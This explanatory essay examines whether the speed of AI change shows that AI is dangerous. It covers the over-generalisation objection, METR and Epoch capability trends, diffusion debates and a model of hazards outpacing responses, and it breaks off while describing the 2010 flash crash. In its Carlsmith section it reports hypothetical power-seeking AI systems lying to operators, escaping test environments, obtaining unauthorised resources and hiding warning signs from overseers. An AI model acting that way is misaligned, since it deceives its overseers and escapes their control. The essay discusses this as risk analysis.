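# Does the speed of change show that AI is dangerous? The over-generalisation objection and the record of fast technologies

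## The speed argument for AI risk and the objection that it covers too much

The speed argument is one of several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity. The reasoning is that AI will make events move too fast for people to control, and that a future outside human control will probably be bad. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and affect the world, lists replies beside the argument on its wiki. One of them is the over-generalisation objection, which is that the same reasoning, if sound, would justify worry about many technologies that are not especially dangerous.

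An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. A technology has catastrophic potential if it could cause harm on the scale of a civilisation, whether or not it has done so. The definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction because, as Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, people who study these risks worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that humanity survives, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny under which most future people live wretchedly. The speed argument needs this wider definition because it concerns people losing their say over the future, which could happen even if they survive.

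### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the claim that advances in AI may tend to produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. The next claim is that people need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less control. Grace, Young and Hart count ordinary safety routines as part of control: noticing a problem when it appears, responding before it grows, adjusting course, preparing for trouble in advance, and understanding a situation before choosing what to do about it. At the extreme, they argue, events could become so fast that human involvement in them is negligible. Harm appears only in the final premise, which is that if people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human lights.

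A car's stopping distance illustrates the argument. It is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while the brakes work. A driver who takes a second and a half to react at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres before touching the pedal. At twice the speed, the driver travels 90 metres, and better brakes would not shorten that distance. Similarly, a shutdown procedure or a law might work perfectly once someone applies it and still come too late.

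*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) replaced the car with Tetris, a computer game in which blocks fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the player loses. Tetris perhaps illustrates the middle of the argument better, since the player's choices get worse well before they stop mattering. But both comparisons include a hazard that speed did not create. The car is in danger only if there is something in front of it, and in Tetris the blocks pile up to the top unless somebody steers them. In the argument itself, the hazard comes from the premise that an unsteered future is a bad one, which Grace, Young and Hart state without defending.

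The argument is also worded cautiously, with premises that AI "may tend to" produce rapid change and that the pace "could" become too fast. These support the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible but leave its probability open. In Grace and Young's shorter version, AI advances "will" produce very rapid changes, which is much harder to establish.

### What is supposed to be fast

Grace, Young and Hart note that the argument may work with several meanings of speed, and they list four.

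One version of the speed argument is that AI systems act much faster than the people whose work they take over. This has been classed as a form of a different argument, that people will lose control because AI outclasses them at making decisions, with speed as one way it does so. A second version is that engineers will build new AI systems much faster than earlier engineers built technologies of similar impact. A third is that AI will produce new technologies outside AI, such as weapons, much faster than comparable ones arrived before. The last is that technological change will transform society much faster than it used to.

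The versions differ in what they measure speed against. One compares how fast AI acts with how fast people act, which is the comparison the argument needs, because its central premise is about how much time people have. The others compare AI with past technologies, but a technology can break a historical record without being too fast for people to control. It could spread faster than any before it and still leave regulators several years to respond, while an ordinary automated system might do its damage in seconds.

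The version about weapons raises another difficulty, because it overlaps with a different argument for AI risk. If AI helps someone design a new pathogen in a month instead of a decade, the speed matters, but most of the danger comes from the pathogen. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* covers this danger in a separate entry on catastrophic tools. The list opens with a caution that its ten arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. Someone persuaded by both the speed argument and the tools argument may therefore be counting the same reason for worry twice.

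### The objection and its two halves

Four of the five counterarguments that AI Impacts lists are objections to specific points in the speed argument. It is unclear whether AI will generally accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology do. It is also unclear whether deliberate steering plays a large part in the survival of civilisations, so losing it might do less harm than the argument assumes. AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the arrival of new ones. Anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity, rather than a smaller catastrophe, should carry a heavy burden of proof.

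The over-generalisation objection is different because a person could accept every premise and still raise it. According to AI Impacts, the argument lends weight to worries about many different technologies, and it remains "unclear that it is predictive of which are seemingly worth worrying about". The objection has some force because only the first premise mentions AI. The others are about people and rapid change in general, so they would stay the same if AI were replaced with another source of very rapid change.

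Grace and Young's shorter list includes two objections to the speed argument. This objection is not one of them, but they raise similar ones against other arguments there. They note that the argument that AI may give some people the power to impose their own values applies to anything that empowers humans, and they answer the argument from AI's large impacts with a comparison to electricity. They also point out that the argument that competent AI agents will pursue goals of their own appears to cover corporations too, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". This last wording is probably the clearest statement of what an answer to this type of objection must provide, which is some feature that separates AI from the harmless cases.

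The sentence on the wiki combines two claims. The first is that the argument supports concern about many technologies, and the second is that speed does not predict which technologies deserve concern. Either claim could be true without the other.

Suppose that ten of 100 technologies could cause a catastrophe, and that 40 of the 100 are fast, including all ten dangerous ones. The speed argument then supports worry about 30 harmless technologies, so the objection that it covers too much is right. Yet speed predicts danger rather well, because a quarter of the fast technologies are dangerous and none of the slow ones are. Now suppose that only ten of the 100 are fast, and that one of these is dangerous, along with nine of the 90 slow ones. The argument then covers few technologies, so the objection fails, but speed does not help predict danger because one technology in ten is dangerous in both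 groups.

Two words limit the objection. "Unclear" means that nobody has shown speed to be predictive, which is weaker than a finding that it is not, and a survey of past technologies could settle the matter either way. "Seemingly" makes the standard of comparison present opinion about which technologies are worth worrying about, and that opinion may overestimate or underestimate the danger of a new technology.

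### What a careful holder of the argument claims

AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as an example of someone who discusses the argument favourably, and he is the only person its list names as a probable endorser. Young put the chance that any given person on the list would accept such a use of their words at 80%. Carlsmith's main argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) was a different one. He argued that people may build capable AI systems that plan ahead, that some of them may seek power in ways nobody intended, and that humanity could permanently lose control to them. He put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

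Carlsmith considers the speed of AI progress when he asks whether people would correct the problem in time. Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones and more likely to misbehave where someone will catch them. He therefore expects that, if AI systems do tend to seek power, people will see it first in comparatively weak ones, which might lie to their operators, break out of a closed test environment or obtain resources without authorisation. He calls such episodes warning shots. If highly capable systems arrive very soon after the first significant warning shots, researchers and governments have less time to take in the evidence and act on it. In his account, rapid escalation also does harm by disrupting society more widely and by turning a lead of a few months over competitors into a larger advantage in capability.

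He qualifies the point in a footnote, at the suggestion of the researcher Ben Garfinkel, noting that some decisions, such as recalling a product, take little time. How much a short interval matters therefore depends on what response is needed. A company can withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon, but finding out why it misbehaved, or agreeing on an international rule, may take years.

Carlsmith also does not think that slow progress would make people safe. His main argument does not assume rapid escalation, and he thinks serious risk can arise without it. People may recognise a problem and fail to solve it, or train a system to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems may show fewer warning signs, because they are better at predicting what their overseers will notice. Some developers may also continue despite the risk, for profit or advantage. He compares this with climate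 change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, high levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote.

So Carlsmith claims much less than the four-step argument that AI Impacts quotes him to support. The passage supports the premise that people need time to keep control, but not the premise that a future without human steering is bad in itself, and the danger throughout comes from AI systems that seek power. Public appeals have since taken a similar line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees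 of AI companies had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI if that became necessary.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who link speed with danger may be making any of three claims, and much of the disagreement over the objection seems to come from treating them as one.

The strongest claim is that any technology that changes the world fast enough threatens catastrophe, whatever else is true of it. The four-step argument comes close to this claim, because the only hazards it describes are the pace of events and the loss of control that follows. A single technology that was fast enough and did no great harm would refute the claim. Its defenders can answer that the technology was not fast enough, since Grace, Young and Hart have in mind a pace at which human involvement is negligible. That answer protects the claim, but it also makes past technologies nearly useless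 as evidence for it.

A more modest claim is that speed is evidence of danger. If so, dangerous technologies would be fast more often than harmless ones, with plenty of exceptions on both sides. Examples of harmless fast technologies don't refute this, just as coughing is a symptom of pneumonia even though many people who cough don't have it. Testing the claim requires comparing how common speed is among dangerous and harmless technologies. The claim also doesn't require speed to cause the harm. A powerful scientific discovery might produce both rapid progress and dangerous uses, and speed would then be a useful sign of danger even if slowing the technology down made nobody safer. The part of the objection that concerns prediction calls this claim into question.

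The remaining possibility is that speed worsens dangers that exist for other reasons. On this view, people would handle the same hazard better if they had more time. Carlsmith's point about warning shots has this form. The claim does not imply that fast technologies are usually dangerous, or even that they are dangerous more often than slow ones. But it cannot show by itself that AI is dangerous, which requires a separate account of the hazard. Carlsmith's report spends far more space explaining why AI systems might seek power, and why people might deploy them anyway, than it does discussing pace.

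## Kinds of technological speed and how AI ranks on each

Testing these claims requires specifying the kind of speed. Improvement rate is how much a technology's performance rises per year. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in performance, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, and operating speed is how fast the machine acts. The broadest measure is the pace of change across society, which economists usually approximate with growth in output per person or per hour worked. AI has improved very quickly and reached a great many people, but it looks much less exceptional in how heavily people use it or how much it has changed the economy.

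### Improvement rate

The best-known figures for AI come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

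In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, a quantity grows by a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

METR warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. Changing the tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure, and METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

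The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

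METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

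This gap matters because most of the measured progress is on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is harder to do when success is vague or slow to confirm. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that this difference is growing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her own organisation, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Both results are reasons not to read a doubled time horizon as a doubling of useful work, though neither shows that AI is improving slowly.

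Epoch AI publishes a second measure, an index that combines scores from many AI tests into one scale. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had gained only six points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth sped up in April 2024, from about eight points a year to 15.

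The index has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's horizons have grown exponentially, even though both describe many of the same models. Capability has no natural unit, so neither shape is the true one. Comparing rates on a single scale is safer, and the newest evidence of this kind points to a further acceleration at Anthropic, where METR examined internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

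Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR also cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Epoch's index shows no comparable change among released models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's September 2026 model a score of 166, within a point of the existing trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests this is because the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

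Even the slowest of METR's figures is high by historical standards. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M1 chip had 16 billion in 2020, so transistor counts grew about 1.4-fold a year. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, so each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much sequencing every year. According to Our World in Data, solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation, so each dollar bought about 1.14 times as much solar capacity every year.

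AI comes first in this comparison, at 3.6 or more, but the units are not equivalent. When solar panels get cheaper, a buyer can spend the savings on more panels. But when an AI system goes from handling one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, its user may gain a great deal or almost nothing, depending on where the difficult part of the work lies.

### Discontinuity

A technology can improve quickly without ever jumping ahead of its earlier trend. Researchers measure a jump by extending that trend and calculating how many years it would have taken to reach the new level. AI Impacts has applied this method to many historical technologies.

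Epoch AI's data allow a similar calculation for AI. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 143 in December 2024, when the trend for models without reasoning was at about 134. At that trend's slower rate, reaching o1's score would have taken more than another year. o1 also scored above the range in which Epoch would expect 90% of new leading models on that trend to fall. Progress then continued at the faster rate, so this looks more like a change of pace than a single leap.

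DNA sequencing had a much larger jump. The cost of sequencing a genome halved about every 19 months between 2001 and 2007, falling to about $7 million. New machines then cut it to around $340,000 within a year, a drop that would have taken seven years at the earlier rate. Transistor counts grew rapidly for decades without a comparable jump.

Amar Bhidé, a scholar of business and innovation, argues that AI evolves gradually, as earlier technologies did. The public record mostly supports him on the absence of sudden jumps. But gradual change can still be fast, and many people who expect very rapid change do not predict a sudden jump. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this point. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The paper compares such change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous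 but too steep to ski down.

### Operating speed

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks in human working time, not how fast AI works. A model with a 16-hour horizon does not necessarily run for 16 hours. METR finds that when AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. They write code quickly, look up less, and often get a program right in one attempt where a person would revise it repeatedly. METR gives no exact figure because the time varies with the company running the model and with the setup.

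Working at several times human speed is modest for a machine. ENIAC, an electronic computer unveiled in 1946, performed 5,000 additions a second. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal. These machines are far faster than people at one operation specified in advance. AI systems have a smaller speed advantage across a much wider range of work, including choosing what to do next.

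Other steps in a process can also use up the time that fast AI systems save. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR does about 1,000 separate runs, which it says should take roughly a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair, and several people check suspicious results.

### Diffusion

Researchers measure a technology's diffusion by counting its users, asking them how much they use it, or timing how long passes between its invention and its adoption. These methods give very different results for AI.

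ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The personal computer had reached 20% within three years of its first mass-market product, and the internet had done so after two years. Electricity spread much more slowly, reaching only about 35% of American homes by 1920, though Thomas Edison had opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882.

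AI looks less remarkable when measured by hours of use. In the same survey, people used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. Firms adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports US Census Bureau survey data in which 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 5.4% did so five months later. Use has grown since then, but these figures show that many people can try a technology before it is used much in production.

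The comparison with computers also favours AI for reasons that have little to do with the technology's importance. A household in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, whereas many people in 2022 needed only a web browser and an account. AI companies could use computers, phones and networks that had taken decades to put in place.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found that, across 15 technologies and 166 countries, adoption came on average 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Fast adoption of AI would fit that trend, but how fast it looks depends on the starting date. The two-year figure counts from the release of a popular product, while the underlying research on neural networks is many decades older. Solar panels show how long the full process can take. Engineers at Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical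 cell in 1954, and 70 years later solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, according to the energy research group Ember.

### The dispute over AI as "normal technology"

The AI Futures Project and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree mainly about whether diffusion or improvement matters more. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that a long chain of events separates building from deployment. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions will control the pace of its effects, as they did with other powerful technologies. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity.

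In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to wide adaptation into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Some individuals adopt the product early, and wider adaptation comes last. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Narayanan thinks adoption is slower than invention because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new business models, according to an interview by O'Reilly.

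Some of their evidence comes from uses where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether an offender will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours, because a car cannot safely learn by making millions of mistakes on the road.

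Narayanan and Kapoor also think popular adoption figures count access as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users compares it with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and that the chart stops after two months, before the difficult part of diffusion begins. They say user numbers had only doubled a year later.

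AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot the same day without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. In a survey of government employees, 51% used it daily or several times a week. The group attributes this to general-purpose assistants understanding ordinary language, so they need little of the installation and training that slowed earlier systems.

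The two sides interpret the evidence about doctors differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but much of that use was routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use sensible, because an unreliable system can still help a doctor notice a mistake. The group responds to the low number of working hours involving AI by arguing that hours are a poor guide to influence. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could take a consequential policy from a chatbot in one session.

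The evidence seems to support the AI Futures Project's view that AI gets past institutional barriers easily, but also Narayanan and Kapoor's view that this changes little. Many people in an institution may use a tool it has not approved. But a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still decides what to prescribe, and the hospital works much as it did before.

The disagreement is sharper over AI companies. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, so it does not require AI to spread evenly through the economy. Laboratories face few regulatory barriers and are skilled at using AI. If they use it to build better AI, the group expects a self-reinforcing cycle within two to ten years, ending in systems capable enough to overcome many other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI come from laws,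 organisations and the need to experiment in the real world, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

METR's findings at Anthropic are the most relevant evidence so far, and they partly support both sides. METR found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, mostly through AI, which is the sort of effect the AI Futures Project predicted inside a laboratory. Infobae also reports that staff used AI chiefly as an assistant, and that in informal polls some thought it let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and noted that individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company. If the answers were even roughly right, most of the individual gain did not carry over to the organisation, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

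Which measure of speed matters to the argument depends on the danger. If a danger arises only once hospitals, banks and governments rely on AI, it can grow no faster than that reliance. A danger that could come from one laboratory or one determined user does not depend on wider adoption. Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence against rapid change across society, but weaker evidence against a catastrophe that starts with the fastest adopters.

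### The pace of change in society

Economic growth is an imperfect measure of social change because it misses changes in politics, family life and culture, but it allows comparisons over long periods. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, doubling every 35 years. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, doubling roughly every seven years. Most of China's growth came from adopting technologies and ways of organising work that already existed elsewhere, so a society can change very quickly without unusually fast invention.

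New technologies have tended to affect economic growth late. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* notes that for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Similarly, computers had been in commercial use since the 1950s, but the best-known rise in US productivity growth associated with them came between about 1995 and 2004, when output per hour grew by around 3% a year. Productivity growth then slowed to about half that rate for more than a decade, although computers kept improving.

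For AI, the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming implied a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125% and 0.875% by August 2024. That range comes from multiplying the share of working hours in which people used AI by an assumed gain of 25% in those hours, not from measuring output. A gain this small would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes in productivity. Heavier use since then should have made it larger, if the assumed 25% is right. The small early effect is weak evidence of how large the eventual one will be, because someone looking at the statistics in 1900 would also have seen only a small effect from electricity.

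The measures can therefore rank the same technologies in almost opposite orders. DNA sequencing improved faster than transistor counts and made a much bigger jump, yet computers changed the economy far more. Electricity spread slowly but transformed almost everything. AI ranks near the top for improvement and early reach, but its effect on the economy had barely begun when the best adoption figures were collected.

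| Technology | Improvement per year | Sudden jumps | Diffusion | Operating speed | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Very fast: time horizons grew 3.6 to 17 times, depending on the period | Moderate: more than a year of progress in 2024 | Wide but shallow: 40% of US adults, at most 3.5% of working hours in 2024 | Several times human speed on tasks it completes | Small in 2024: an estimated gain in productivity of under 1% |
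| Computers | Fast: transistor counts grew about 1.4 times | No comparable leap in transistor counts | Fairly fast: personal computers reached 20% within three years | Thousands of additions a second by 1946 | Large, but decades late |
| DNA sequencing | Fast: about 1.8 times as much per dollar | Large: seven years of progress in one | Narrow: mainly laboratories and clinics | Far faster than sequencing by hand | Small |
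| Solar panels | Slow: about 1.14 times as much per dollar | Mostly gradual | Slow: 7% of world electricity after 70 years | Not applicable | Modest so far |
| Electricity | Gradual over decades | Mostly gradual | Slow: 35% of US homes after 38 years | Not applicable | Very large, but nearly 40 years late |

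## How speed makes a hazard harder to control

The claim that speed worsens existing dangers is the easiest of the three to make precise. Suppose that a harm has size H when people could first notice it, and that it doubles every T months. People take L months to notice the harm, decide what to do and act. By the time their response takes effect, the harm has doubled L/T times and reached H × 2^(L/T). The result is a catastrophe if this exceeds C, the size beyond which people cannot repair the damage.

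If the harm doubles every 24 months and the response takes 24 months, the harm is twice its original size when the response arrives. If it doubles every four months, it goes through six doublings in that time and reaches 64 times its original size. Suppose the harm passes the point of no return at 50 times its original size. The two-year response would then be too late in the fast case, though not in the slow one. A six-month response would be early enough even in the fast case, because the harm would grow only about 2.8-fold.

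Rearranging the formula gives a deadline of T × log₂(C/H) months. In this example, people have just over 11 years if the harm doubles every 24 months and about 22.6 months if it doubles every four months. In the fast case, the two-year response comes about six weeks too late. Early warning also gains less time when growth is fast. Noticing the harm at half its size adds one doubling time, which is two years in the slow case and four months in the fast one.

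Epidemics fit the model fairly well. In March 2020, Covid-19 infections in the UK were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay, which is short for a government, allowed about two doublings. That June, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the death toll.

If H is zero, speed adds nothing, because doubling zero still gives zero. Speed also matters much less if the harm stops growing before it reaches the point of no return. The Slammer computer worm of January 2003 doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds at first, and reached most of its potential victims within ten minutes. No human response could have kept up. But only about 75,000 machines had the flaw it exploited, so it ran out of targets after disrupting some banks and airlines for a weekend.

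T in the formula is the doubling time of a harm, so using a doubling time for AI capability, such as METR's, would also be a mistake. Nobody has shown that harm from AI grows in step with the length of the tasks AI can complete.

### Why responses take so long

Three accounts from outside AI research help explain why response times are long, either in themselves or compared with the time available. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of failures in nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. He called a system tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack and no easy way to pause or make substitutions. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a failure spreads through connected equipment whether or not anyone understands it. A university is loosely coupled, since a crisis in one department leaves the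 others running and gives staff time to improvise.

Perrow thought the worst accidents came from systems that were also complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. Operators of a complex system take longer to respond because they cannot tell what has gone wrong, and tight coupling gives them less time to find out. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took more than two hours to work out that they were losing coolant and shut a backup valve, and by then the reactor core was badly damaged.

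Charles Perrow was pessimistic about fixing this through better management. Tight coupling requires drilled responses set in advance, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, and he doubted that one organisation could do both. Todd La Porte and other researchers replied that air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews had done so for years with very few serious accidents. Their examples are persuasive, but those organisations had practised for decades with hazards that changed slowly. Operators of a technology that changes every few months would get much less practice with any one version.

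In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Rapid diffusion makes this worse by shortening the period in which people know about a problem and can still fix it easily.

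Slow diffusion does not remove the dilemma. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and public health researchers warned about it within two years, but the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, did not stop until 2021. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that would be easy to change if they turned out badly, which shortens the response time without requiring anyone to forecast the harm.

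The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the widening gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". In a 2011 essay, he argued that it arises because many laws are written as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to adapt. US chemical regulation illustrates both causes. Congress passed its main law on toxic substances in 1976 and did not substantially revise it until 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989, but a court struck down most of it two years later.

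Marchant probably overstates the delay when existing law is general enough to cover a new product. A court can hold the maker of a new product liable for negligence without waiting for a statute that mentions the product. But liability usually comes after the harm, so it works best against harms small enough to compensate.

### Whether AI would speed up the response as well

AI Impacts replies that AI will also speed up the response. In the growth model, this reply works if everything happens s times faster. The doubling time then becomes T/s and the response time becomes L/s. Their ratio is unchanged, so the harm when the response arrives is exactly as large as it would have been in a slower world.

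The result changes if part of the response cannot go faster. If a months of the response time are fixed and AI shortens the other b months to b/s, the response takes a + b/s months. The harm doubles every T/s months, so it doubles (s × a + b)/T times during the response. This number rises with s for any a above zero. Amdahl's law in computer science is similar. It states that the part of a program that cannot run faster limits the speed of the whole.

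At first, the response in the table takes 24 months and the harm doubles every 24 months. Six months of the response cannot be sped up.

| Speed-up | Harm doubles every | Response takes | Growth before the response arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 24 months | 2-fold |
| 2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 2.4-fold |
| 6 times | 4 months | 9 months | 4.8-fold |
| 12 times | 2 months | 7.5 months | 13-fold |
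| 24 times | 1 month | 6.75 months | 108-fold |

The reply is partly right here. At a sixfold speed-up, the harm would grow 64-fold before a response with no help from AI arrived, so speeding up three quarters of the response makes a large difference. But even if AI made that three quarters instantaneous, the harm would still go through one and a half doublings in the remaining six months, compared with one doubling over the whole response before anything sped up.

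The development of Covid-19 vaccines shows that some parts of a response can move much faster than others. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within about two days. US regulators authorised it in December. Trials took up much of the time in between, as researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Better software could have saved part of the two days spent on design, but it could not have shortened that wait.

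Some hazards can be detected much sooner than others. A program can search network traffic for intrusions continuously, whereas mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure. Software fixes are quick to write but slow to install. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

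Laws and treaties are probably the hardest controls to speed up. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the European Commission proposed it. A harm that doubled every 24 months would roughly triple in that time, while one that doubled every four months would grow about a thousandfold. AI could help officials draft text and compare options, but they would still need to consult the people affected, reconcile competing interests and win votes. For a treaty, governments also have to trust one another or agree on inspections.

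Governments could shorten these stages by handing more of the decisions to AI, but that would remove people from the process, which is the loss of control that the speed argument warns about. It might still be worth doing for narrow decisions, such as blocking a cyberattack, where people can set the goal beforehand and check the result afterwards.

A better version of the reply is that hazards also have stages nobody can hurry. Suppose that c months of the harm's doubling time are fixed. If AI made everything else almost instantaneous, the number of doublings before a response would approach a/c. When a is six months and c is 12, the harm would grow only 1.4-fold, less than it did before the speed-up. When c is one month, it would grow 64-fold. Acceleration is therefore most worrying where a hazard can spread as software but the response needs institutions. It is less worrying, and may even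 help, where the hazard needs factories or long experiments and people can respond with software. AI could also speed up the response to a danger it does not accelerate, such as a natural pandemic.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets have already had an emergency that began and ended before officials could respond. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses trading records to reconstruct what followed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster when trading volume rose, even if volume was rising because prices were collapsing.

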